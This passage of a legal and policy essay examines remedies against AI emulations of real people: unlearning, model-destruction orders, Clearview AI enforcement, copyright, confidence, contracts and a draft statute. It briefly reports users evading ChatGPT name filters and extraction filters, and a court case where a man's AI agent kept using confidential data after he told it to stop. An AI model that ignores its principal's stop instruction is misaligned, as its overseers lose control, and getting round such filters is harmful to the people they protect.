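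Tests so far suggest that unlearning methods don't reliably remove information from a model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities and found that models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. Rounding the weights to four bits, a routine way to save memory, raised the figure to 83%. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2025) retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten. This restored 88% of their original accuracy on other forgotten facts.

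*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model can pass the standard tests for forgetting information and still reveal it when a user rewords the question or asks the model to play a role. This is a particular problem for removing an emulation, because asking a general model to play a role is the simplest way to emulate someone.

Even with a perfect unlearning method, somebody could paste ten of the columnist's articles into the prompt, and the model would again have what it needs to imitate her. Shumailov and colleagues, who named this problem "ununlearning" in 2024, argue that developers would also have to filter what users do with a model.

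Filtering takes less work than unlearning. A company can set its system to refuse requests to speak as a particular person, or check each answer before the user sees it. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names. These included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as imprisoned for bribery, and David Mayer, a name OpenAI said its system had flagged by mistake. Blocking a name affects everyone who shares it, and users can often get around the block by describing the person instead.

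Filters that block particular passages have similar gaps. Ippolito and colleagues built one that stopped a model from repeating any of its training text word for word, but users could still extract the text by asking for small changes of style. A filter also works only while the company controls the system, because anyone who has downloaded a model can run it without one.

It is difficult to verify that a company has removed someone's data from a model. Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that different training data can produce the same weights, so an auditor cannot establish from the weights alone that a developer has unlearned anything. The auditor would have to check the procedure the developer used to remove the data. If the developer trained an adapter for one person, someone may also have copied it before it was deleted. Regulators therefore tend to rely on a signed statement and the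 threat of penalties for a false one.

### Orders to destroy models

The FTC has ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* traces the remedy to 2019, when the FTC used it against Cambridge Analytica. The best-known example is its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had turned on face recognition automatically for most users and had broken its promise to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The company had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos and videos. The order covered models developed "in whole or in part" from users' biometric information, as Washington Legal Foundation (2021) notes, so Everalbum could not keep a model by arguing that most of its training data had come from elsewhere.

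Similar orders became common under Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, but the commission has since become more reluctant to issue them. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador, who said in March that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out. The FTC's settlement with OkCupid, announced the same day, required no deletion, and neither did its $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data. Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, nevertheless told the agency in April that it had deleted the OkCupid photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them.

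South Korea used the remedy in January 2025. Kakao Pay, a payment service, had sent information about its users to Alipay, which built a model to score how likely each user was to run out of money. According to PIPC (2025), South Korea's data protection authority, Kakao Pay had not obtained proper consent, and its daily transfers eventually covered about 40 million people. The authority fined Kakao Pay and ordered Alipay to destroy the model. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that a Seoul court upheld the sanctions against Kakao Pay in June 2026. The court did not rule on the order against Alipay.

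Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that the remedy can be excessive, because a company might have to destroy a whole model over a little unlawful data that contributed nothing to the harm. American courts have had related concerns in copyright cases. One judge refused music publishers' request to stop Anthropic from training future models on their lyrics, partly because the list of songs kept growing and the order would have been hard to manage, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*.

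These objections hardly apply to an emulation of one named person. The negotiator's bigger problem is getting a deletion order at all. She can complain to the FTC but can't make it act. The FTC's case against Everalbum rested on broken promises to customers, but the firm in the *private forecast* never promised her anything. In Europe she has her own right to erasure, and authorities can also order deletion.

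Preventing training may be easier than reversing it. In June 2025 an Amsterdam court temporarily barred Meta from using one man's data, in a dispute over AI training and combining data from different services. According to Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms*, the court left the main legal questions open and acted mainly because Meta's use of the data would have been irreversible. A former employee who hears that her old employer plans to build a *workplace stand-in* could make the same argument.

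### Clearview AI and the limits of enforcement

Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has resisted European regulators. Its clients, mainly police forces and security agencies outside Europe, upload a picture of someone and get back similar faces with links to where they appeared. According to the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the database holds tens of billions of images. Clearview also collected captions, names of social media profiles and people's descriptions of themselves. Its own software followed some websites' instructions not to copy their pages, but the company also used contractors whose software ignored them.

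People could find out that they were in Clearview's database. In 2020 Matthias Marx, a German computer scientist, sent the company a photograph of himself and asked what it held, and it replied with pictures of him. He complained to Hamburg's data protection authority, which told Clearview to delete the numbers that described his face but did not order it to delete the photographs.

Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million because the company had not shown that it was complying with the first decision. According to noyb, Clearview ignored the EU authorities and challenged only the British fine, so in October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria.

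The UK's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7,552,800 in May 2022 and served it with an enforcement notice. A lower tribunal held in 2023 that the Commissioner had no power to do either, because Clearview served foreign law enforcement. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025 and sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the rules.

The Clearview ruling matters for emulation because a foreign firm comes under the GDPR if it monitors people's behaviour. Clearview argued that monitoring requires more than collecting and sorting data, but the judges held that it includes automatically collecting and storing data so that someone, possibly another company, can profile people later. They compared the database to a hotel's security camera, which monitors guests even if nobody watches the recording. On this reading, a consultancy in Chicago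 that gathers a British negotiator's posts to build an emulation is probably monitoring her even before anyone uses it.

The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge to the ruling on 19–21 October 2026 and may overturn it. Rijo (2026) explains in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* that one question is whether Clearview itself monitors anyone, and another is whether its work is sufficiently related to monitoring by its clients. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview also argued that an order to delete data could end its business.

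Americans have had little more success. A class settlement would have given people in Clearview's database a share of the value of a 23% stake in the company. In July 2026 a federal appeals court rejected it, calling the benefits "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

A regulator has much more power over the supermarket chain in Rotterdam, which has shops and bank accounts in the EU, than over a foreign company with neither. The regulator may be unable to collect a fine of any size from the foreign company.

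### Copyright in the source material

A person who can't stop an emulation directly may be able to object to the use of their writing to make it. The author of a letter normally owns the copyright in its words, even though the recipient owns the paper. In 1987 J.D. Salinger used this rule to stop a biography by Ian Hamilton that quoted and closely paraphrased letters Salinger had sent, which Hamilton had found in university libraries. The appeals court said Hamilton could report the facts in the letters but not copy how Salinger had expressed them.

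Copyright gives a person only a limited claim against an emulation of her. It covers a long email or a blog post she wrote, but perhaps not a short message such as "running late, sorry", and it does not cover her style, her opinions or the facts of her life. She can object if the builder copied her posts to train the model, but not merely because the model writes new sentences that sound like her.

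In the United States, the builder will probably argue that training is fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in California accepted this defense for language models trained on books, although one excluded pirated copies that the developer had kept in a library. Those models were not built to replace a particular plaintiff, so the seller of the *named chatbot* would have a weaker argument. The writer would also have to register her work with the Copyright Office before suing over it. If she registered it only after the copying began, she normally couldn't claim statutory damages or legal fees. Hardly anyone registers their emails, though journalists sometimes register their articles.

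European courts disagree about whether a model itself can be an unlawful copy. A Munich court held in November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics, while the High Court in London found that the weights of Stability AI's model did not contain copies of Getty's photographs. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* describes the two rulings as opposites. The Munich decision is under appeal, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). In July 2026 the same court ruled against the music generator Suno because it reproduced well-known songs in response to relatively simple prompts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. A writer might therefore get an adapter itself banned in Munich if it reproduces her old columns on request, but probably not if it has only picked up her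 habits.

Copyright is least useful for the *workplace stand-in*, because employers usually own what employees write as part of their jobs. In *Digital avatars spark debates over human rights, ethics and job security* (Chen, 2026), the Chinese lawyer Meng Zedong makes a similar point about design drawings and technical plans, which he contrasts with an employee's logical thinking and communication habits. The former friend in the *home-made chatbot* case owns the copyright in her longer messages, but a court might well excuse private copying, and she would struggle to show financial loss.

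### Confidences and contracts

Breach of confidence suits the home-made chatbot better. In English law, the information must be confidential, the recipient must have received it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence, and the recipient must have used it without permission. Private use can be enough. Courts have applied this to personal relationships since at least the 1960s, when the Duchess of Argyll stopped her former husband from revealing secrets of their marriage. American courts recognise such claims more narrowly, mostly against doctors, lawyers and others with professional duties.

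People already build such chatbots. A free tool called ex-skill uses WeChat history to imitate how a former romantic partner talks, including their cold one-word replies, according to City News Service. A person who told her boyfriend about an illness presumably expected him to remember it and perhaps reread the message, but she may not have expected him to upload it to an AI company. That upload is probably her best argument for removal. If he runs the model on his own laptop, a judge might see little difference between talking to the chatbot and rereading old messages. An order to delete the chatbot would also be hard to enforce without searching his home.

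The law of confidence helps the former employee less, because most confidential material in her mailbox belongs to her employer or its customers. She could still object to the use of messages about her health or a grievance.

A court order protecting confidential information can cover every way of building a model. In a recent US case, the company Capconvert got a temporary order barring a man named Brown from using bots developed, trained or prompted by anyone with its confidential data. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that Brown's AI agent kept using the data after he says he told it to stop, and that the court held him responsible. Someone seeking an order against an emulation could use similar wording, because an order that mentioned only training would not cover a model that was only prompted with the person's data.

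A contract is likely to be more useful against an AI stand-in for an employee than copyright or the law of confidence. Legal experts told Caixin that an employment contract does not automatically allow an employer to use someone's personal information or personality traits in AI indefinitely. An employee can ask for a clause that rules out an emulation, or she can sell permission. Hou quotes an anonymous company source who said the former employee in Shandong had agreed to his digital double. The best time for an employee to negotiate may be when she leaves, since the employer often wants her to sign a settlement then anyway.

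A union can negotiate for people with less bargaining power. *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that when Spirit Airlines collapsed in 2026, it sold millions of staff emails and Microsoft Teams messages to Google for $10 million. Before a judge approved the sale, the flight attendants' union objected and obtained a privacy agreement meant to anonymise the data. Anonymising the messages would make it harder to emulate a particular flight attendant, although her writing style might still identify her.

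Website terms often forbid scraping, but they are a contract between the website and its users, so usually the website can enforce them and a person whose posts were scraped can't. In 2022 a federal judge found that hiQ, which scraped LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were likely to resign, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. But a judge ruled in 2024 that Meta's terms did not prohibit the data company Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out. If the supermarket chain's analyst logged in to collect the negotiator's posts, the negotiator could report the analyst's account to the platform, though the platform might not act.

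## Should there be a right not to be emulated?

Nobody in the five cases has a general right to refuse emulation. The writer can object to the use of her name and the negotiator to the use of her data, but neither can object just because a machine answers in her place. Several scholars want to give people more control, but some of their proposals would forbid much less than their titles suggest.

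### Owning your AI twin

Jurcys and colleagues argue that people should be the moral and legal owners of their AI twins. They reason that whoever owns the data should own the twin, because the software is an empty shell without the data and could be swapped for another company's. They then apply three tests that go back to Roman property law: an asset must have clear boundaries, be under its owner's exclusive control, and have some value to her. They think that data pass all three if the person has gathered them in her own password-protected store. They expressly exclude information about her held anywhere else, such as online.

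This limit makes the proposal more coherent, but it excludes all five test cases. The companies selling the chatbot and the avatar used published work, the supermarket chain used public posts, the employer used its own mail server, and the former friend's messages were already on the builder's phone. Ownership would mainly help people who commission emulations of themselves, like the diplomat Ušackas. If he owned his twin, the company hosting it could not cut him off from it, and he could move it to a competitor.

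Fenwick and Jurcys go further in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* (2025). They argue that a corporation's replica of a person belongs to that person, and that the law should treat unauthorised duplication as a form of identity theft. This would cover the named chatbot and probably the private forecast. But the ownership claim doesn't follow from the three tests, because the replica is on the corporation's servers and the person has no control over it. The claim has to rest on the idea that a replica is an extension of the person, which is an argument about dignity more than property. Jurcys co-founded Prifina, a personal data company that could benefit if people start storing their own data.

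Most American and European scholars have rejected ownership of personal data, as Jurcys and colleagues acknowledge. One difficulty is that the same data are often about several people. If everyone in a person's chat history owned the data about themselves, that person could hardly have exclusive control of the history.

People can also sell property. Rothman has criticised transferable publicity rights because a performer can end up with a record label or a creditor controlling the use of her identity. Similarly, an employer could add a line to its standard contract assigning it "all rights in any AI model of the employee". After an employee left, the employer would still own her *workplace stand-in* and might be able to stop her from licensing one to a competitor. A legislature could forbid such transfers, but a right that nobody can sell is closer to a German personality right than to ownership.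 Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, call ownership "the wrong frame" and would instead give people enforceable rights to inspect, correct and delete models of their minds.

### Limiting what others may conclude

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, have a different complaint. European law gives people some control over the data that go into an analysis but very little over the conclusions that come out, which they call "economy class" personal data. They propose that a company should have to justify "high-risk" inferences in advance. An inference is high-risk if it invades someone's privacy or damages her reputation. It is also high-risk if it is hard to verify and the company uses it for an important decision, meaning one with legal or similarly significant effects. The company would have to explain:

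1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for this purpose;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

Under the proposal, a person could later challenge an inference she thought unreasonable. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the proposal, also calls for minimum standards for testing inference methods before and after a company starts using them.

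The recruitment agency that gave an emulated applicant 52 out of 100 would find this difficult. Old jokes are a doubtful basis for judging her, and the weak correlations Peng and colleagues found suggest that the score might predict very little. The proposal would offer less protection against the *private forecast*. Setting a milk price is probably not an important decision about the negotiator, so the chain might have to justify inferring that she is in debt but not that she avoids quarrels. The proposal would offer even less protection against the *named chatbot*, unless the chatbot attributed opinions to the writer that damaged her reputation.

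A company could therefore build an emulation if it had a good purpose and good evidence. As emulations become more accurate, companies will find it easier to show that they are reliable, and more will depend on what judges consider "acceptable". Wachter and Mittelstadt also accept that courts would have to weigh the right against trade secrets, free expression and the freedom to run a business.

In *The Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling* (2023), the philosopher Thomas Ploug argues that nobody should use AI to profile a person from public data without her explicit informed consent, because the resulting predictions can expose people to stigma and social control. He cites studies suggesting that models can predict depression from Instagram photos and tweets. His rule would forbid private forecasts made without consent, with no balancing of interests.

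*People Should Have a Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling* (Ploug, 2023) discusses two objections by Holm. Holm argues that people sometimes have reason to prefer social control based on accurate AI predictions. This has some force, because the alternative may be a cruder prediction. For example, an insurer that knows nothing about how a young man drives will charge him the average for young men. Kohl and Eisler (2021) similarly defend data-driven profiling against some of the criticism that it stereotypes people. Holm also objects that letting people consent places an unfair burden on them. This might happen in recruitment, where an employer may suspect that the only applicant who refuses profiling is hiding something.

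The right would also cover much ordinary prediction. Political scientists use software to predict how members of parliament will vote, biographers could use it to trace a minister's changes of mind, and football clubs study where opponents aim their penalties. Exempting scholarship and journalism would help the political scientists and biographers but not the clubs. France already has a narrow law of this kind, which since 2019 has made it a crime to reuse judges' identities to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their job. It protects people with considerable public power, whom others have good reason to study.

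### Duties on builders and users

A human consultant may read a negotiator's posts and write a memo about her without her permission. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) uses chess to suggest why software that models her might need it. Players have always studied their opponents' published games, but they have to work out for themselves what an opponent would do in a new position. A model trained on those games predicts this for them. A player can try a move, see the model's reply, take the move back and try another. She can also run a stronger chess program against the model to find weaknesses she would not have thought to look for. A job applicant could likewise rehearse dozens of times against a model of the interviewer.

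This does differ from reading a memo, although McIlroy-Young and colleagues said it was still an open question whether practising against a model works better than ordinary preparation. The case for a special rule is weaker where practising against a model works no better.

They mostly raise questions rather than propose rules, but they usefully distinguish between the person who creates a model, the one who operates it and the one who interacts with it. A law that binds only creators would not cover a firm that rents a finished emulation from someone else.

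Bukingolts (2025), in *Mimetic AI Systems*, prefers targeted measures to prohibition. AI services would detect attempts to imitate specific people and respond with warnings, consent checks or limits on use. The people imitated could monitor and restrict models of themselves and would receive royalties or usage fees. One suggestion is to find the part of a model that represents a particular person and pay that person whenever it is active. This might trigger a payment even when a user only asks for the person's date of birth. Bukingolts also concedes that someone could trigger payments artificially by flooding the system with requests.

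These measures suit the named chatbot, whose seller already deals with the public. They do little for the negotiator, since the chain could run its own model without any of these checks.

Bonagiri and colleagues pay more attention to secret models. They use the term "shadow twin" for a model of someone's mind that others build without her knowledge or meaningful consent. Under their proposals, she would have a right to know that someone was modelling her and to see the main claims about how she thinks. She could dispute those claims without technical proof that the model was wrong. Builders would need separate permissions to collect her data, model her, run simulations, act in her name and share the results. They would also have to retire a model that became outdated or unsafe.

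The strictest duties would apply to high-risk systems, which include any model of a person that is used by an institution rather than by the person herself. The chain's forecast would qualify, although negotiating over milk is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. A clinic's model of a patient would also qualify, even if it only helped the therapist choose what to say. The proposal does not settle whether the chain must stop if the negotiator objects, and Bonagiri and colleagues leave open which uses the law should ban outright.

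### Consent or harm?

Most of these proposals rely on consent, which Pistilli and Trevelin distrust because nobody can foresee everything a model will produce. They also describe an "autonomy trap", in which agreeing to share data reduces a person's later choices. For example, a borrower who shares her financial records may help a lender build the system that refuses her next loan. Consent also weakens over time, because a company that adapts an existing model often lacks the original training data and so may not know whom to ask. Pistilli and Trevelin mention that the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has agreed with two voice companies to let performers opt in or out, but they are unsure how much protection this gives.

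These are weak reasons to deny people a right to refuse, because a person can refuse without foreseeing every output. They more strongly support keeping licences narrow. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates'* makes the compatible argument that people should treat such systems as tools for particular contexts rather than as general-purpose technology.

A sceptic might say that the law should forbid only harmful uses of emulations. Fraud, harassment and false endorsement are already unlawful in many places, whatever the tool, and legislators could add stricter rules on hiring and lending. Biographers and campaign teams could then carry on as before, and judges would not have to decide how closely a machine resembles someone.

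This approach works reasonably well when an emulation deceives the public. It works badly for the negotiator. The chain's secret rehearsals against a model of her may have lost her money, but she cannot prove it, because she does not know about them and would have to show what price she would have got without them.

The harm-based approach is also hard to apply to an accurate, clearly labelled emulation that takes work away from the person it copies. Fenwick and Jurcys report an argument by Miyahara and Shimizu that cloning a rare talent erodes its value. A writer loses something when her readers switch to a cheap chatbot of her, but the law doesn't normally let writers stop cheaper competitors from taking their readers. Her complaint is stronger if the competitor sells its answers as hers.

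### A model clause

Drafting a rule makes these disagreements easier to see. Suppose a legislature adopted the following clause:

1. Nobody may build or use an emulation of an identifiable living person without her written consent.
2. An emulation is a computer system that someone has set up to produce the statements, choices or reactions of one particular person, and that predicts them better than her age, sex, occupation and similar facts would.
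3. A person is identifiable if the builder or user knows whom the system imitates.
4. Consent must state a purpose, and it ends after three years or when she withdraws it. She cannot sell or waive this right.
5. The clause does not apply to journalism, scholarship, art or satire, or to an individual who builds an emulation for personal use and shares it with nobody.

Each part of the clause reflects a choice that the drafters could have made differently.

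| Drafting choice | In this clause | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The system must beat a prediction from general facts | Cover anything presented as the person, however crude |
| Identifiability | The builder or user knows who she is | Customers or acquaintances must recognise her |
| Stage | Building and use | Only publication, sale or decisions about her |
| Purpose | Any purpose except personal use | Commercial purposes only |
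| Exemptions | A fixed list | A court weighs the interests in each case |
| Duration | Her lifetime, with consent for up to three years | Protection after death, or longer licences such as the ten years in the NO FAKES Act |
| Waiver | Not allowed | Allowed with advice from a lawyer or a union |

The fidelity test makes the *named chatbot* a harder case than it ought to be, because the seller could avoid liability by proving that its chatbot is a poor imitation. Peng and colleagues' results might support that defence, since their full emulations barely outperformed models given only a few demographic facts. The writer could cite Park and colleagues, whose interviews made a clearer difference, and each side's expert would choose the questions that suited its client. A crude product such as Grammarly's Expert Review might escape liability entirely, although Angwin objected to it partly because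 its advice was unlike hers.

The same problem arises with the *talking avatar*, because the clause covers only behaviour, not a face or a voice. If the avatar only reads out scripts a studio has written, the clause doesn't apply at all, and the writer needs a digital replica law.

The clause forbids the *private forecast* if the model works. But it doesn't require the chain to tell the negotiator, so she may never learn that she has a claim. It also covers much more. A buyer might paste three of her emails into an ordinary chatbot and ask it to answer as she would if he offered two cents less. If the answers were good enough, he would have built an unlawful emulation. A campaign that rehearsed a debate against a model of the opposing candidate would also break the law, since campaigning is not journalism. Applying the clause to campaigns would face serious free speech objections in the United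 States.

Even a film recommender might count, because it predicts one customer's choices better than her age and occupation do. Bonagiri and colleagues distinguish recommenders from models of the mind because recommenders usually predict a narrow kind of preference. The drafters could adopt this distinction and cover only systems that respond to open-ended questions, but the chain would then avoid the rule by building a tool that predicts only the negotiator's reaction to milk prices.

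The *workplace stand-in* falls within the clause if the employer imitates one former employee. Because waivers are banned, the employer can't secure permanent permission in her employment contract, though she could still feel pressured to consent to three years of imitation. But an assistant trained on the emails of the employer's five best salespeople, including her, would not imitate "one particular person", even if most of its replies to dairy customers came from her messages. Bukingolts calls such a composite a "proxy figure". If the clause covered every composite, it would also cover a general language model, which imitates millions of people slightly.

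The rules on consent could also hurt an employee who wants to be emulated. An employer will not pay much for an emulation that the employee can have deleted next week. A short notice period would make her permission more valuable, but she would have to put up with the emulation until the period ended.

The *home-made chatbot* is exempt, which seems right if the builder only talks to it. But he might use it to test a hundred messages, find the one most likely to persuade his former friend to meet him, and send it to her. Bukingolts would call this imitation "contained" because only the builder sees it, but it affects someone else, as the chess player's rehearsal does. Removing the exemption would give the authorities a reason to search people's phones for private conversations. Harassment law could deal with unwanted messages without a ruling on whether the chatbot was an emulation, although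 a single persuasive message would probably not count as harassment.

Separate rules would probably work better than this clause. For products offered to the public, the law could drop the accuracy test and require consent whenever the seller presents the product as a particular person. That would cover the named chatbot even if its advice was bad. It would not cover an anonymous chatbot that perfectly reproduces the writer's judgement, but covering that product would give her control over imitations that no customer connects with her. The US Copyright Office's reasons for leaving style unprotected apply here too.

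Requiring companies and public bodies to tell a person when they model her in order to deal with her seems more useful than banning such models. The duty could apply only to models that they keep or use repeatedly, so that a buyer who asks a chatbot one question would not have to send a notice. Once notified, the negotiator could object, and the chain would have to show why its interest should prevail. The GDPR already requires something similar, but an explicit rule for emulations could rule out the argument that a model must stay secret for its forecast to work. If the negotiator knew about the model, she could change her tactics or build a model of the buyer.
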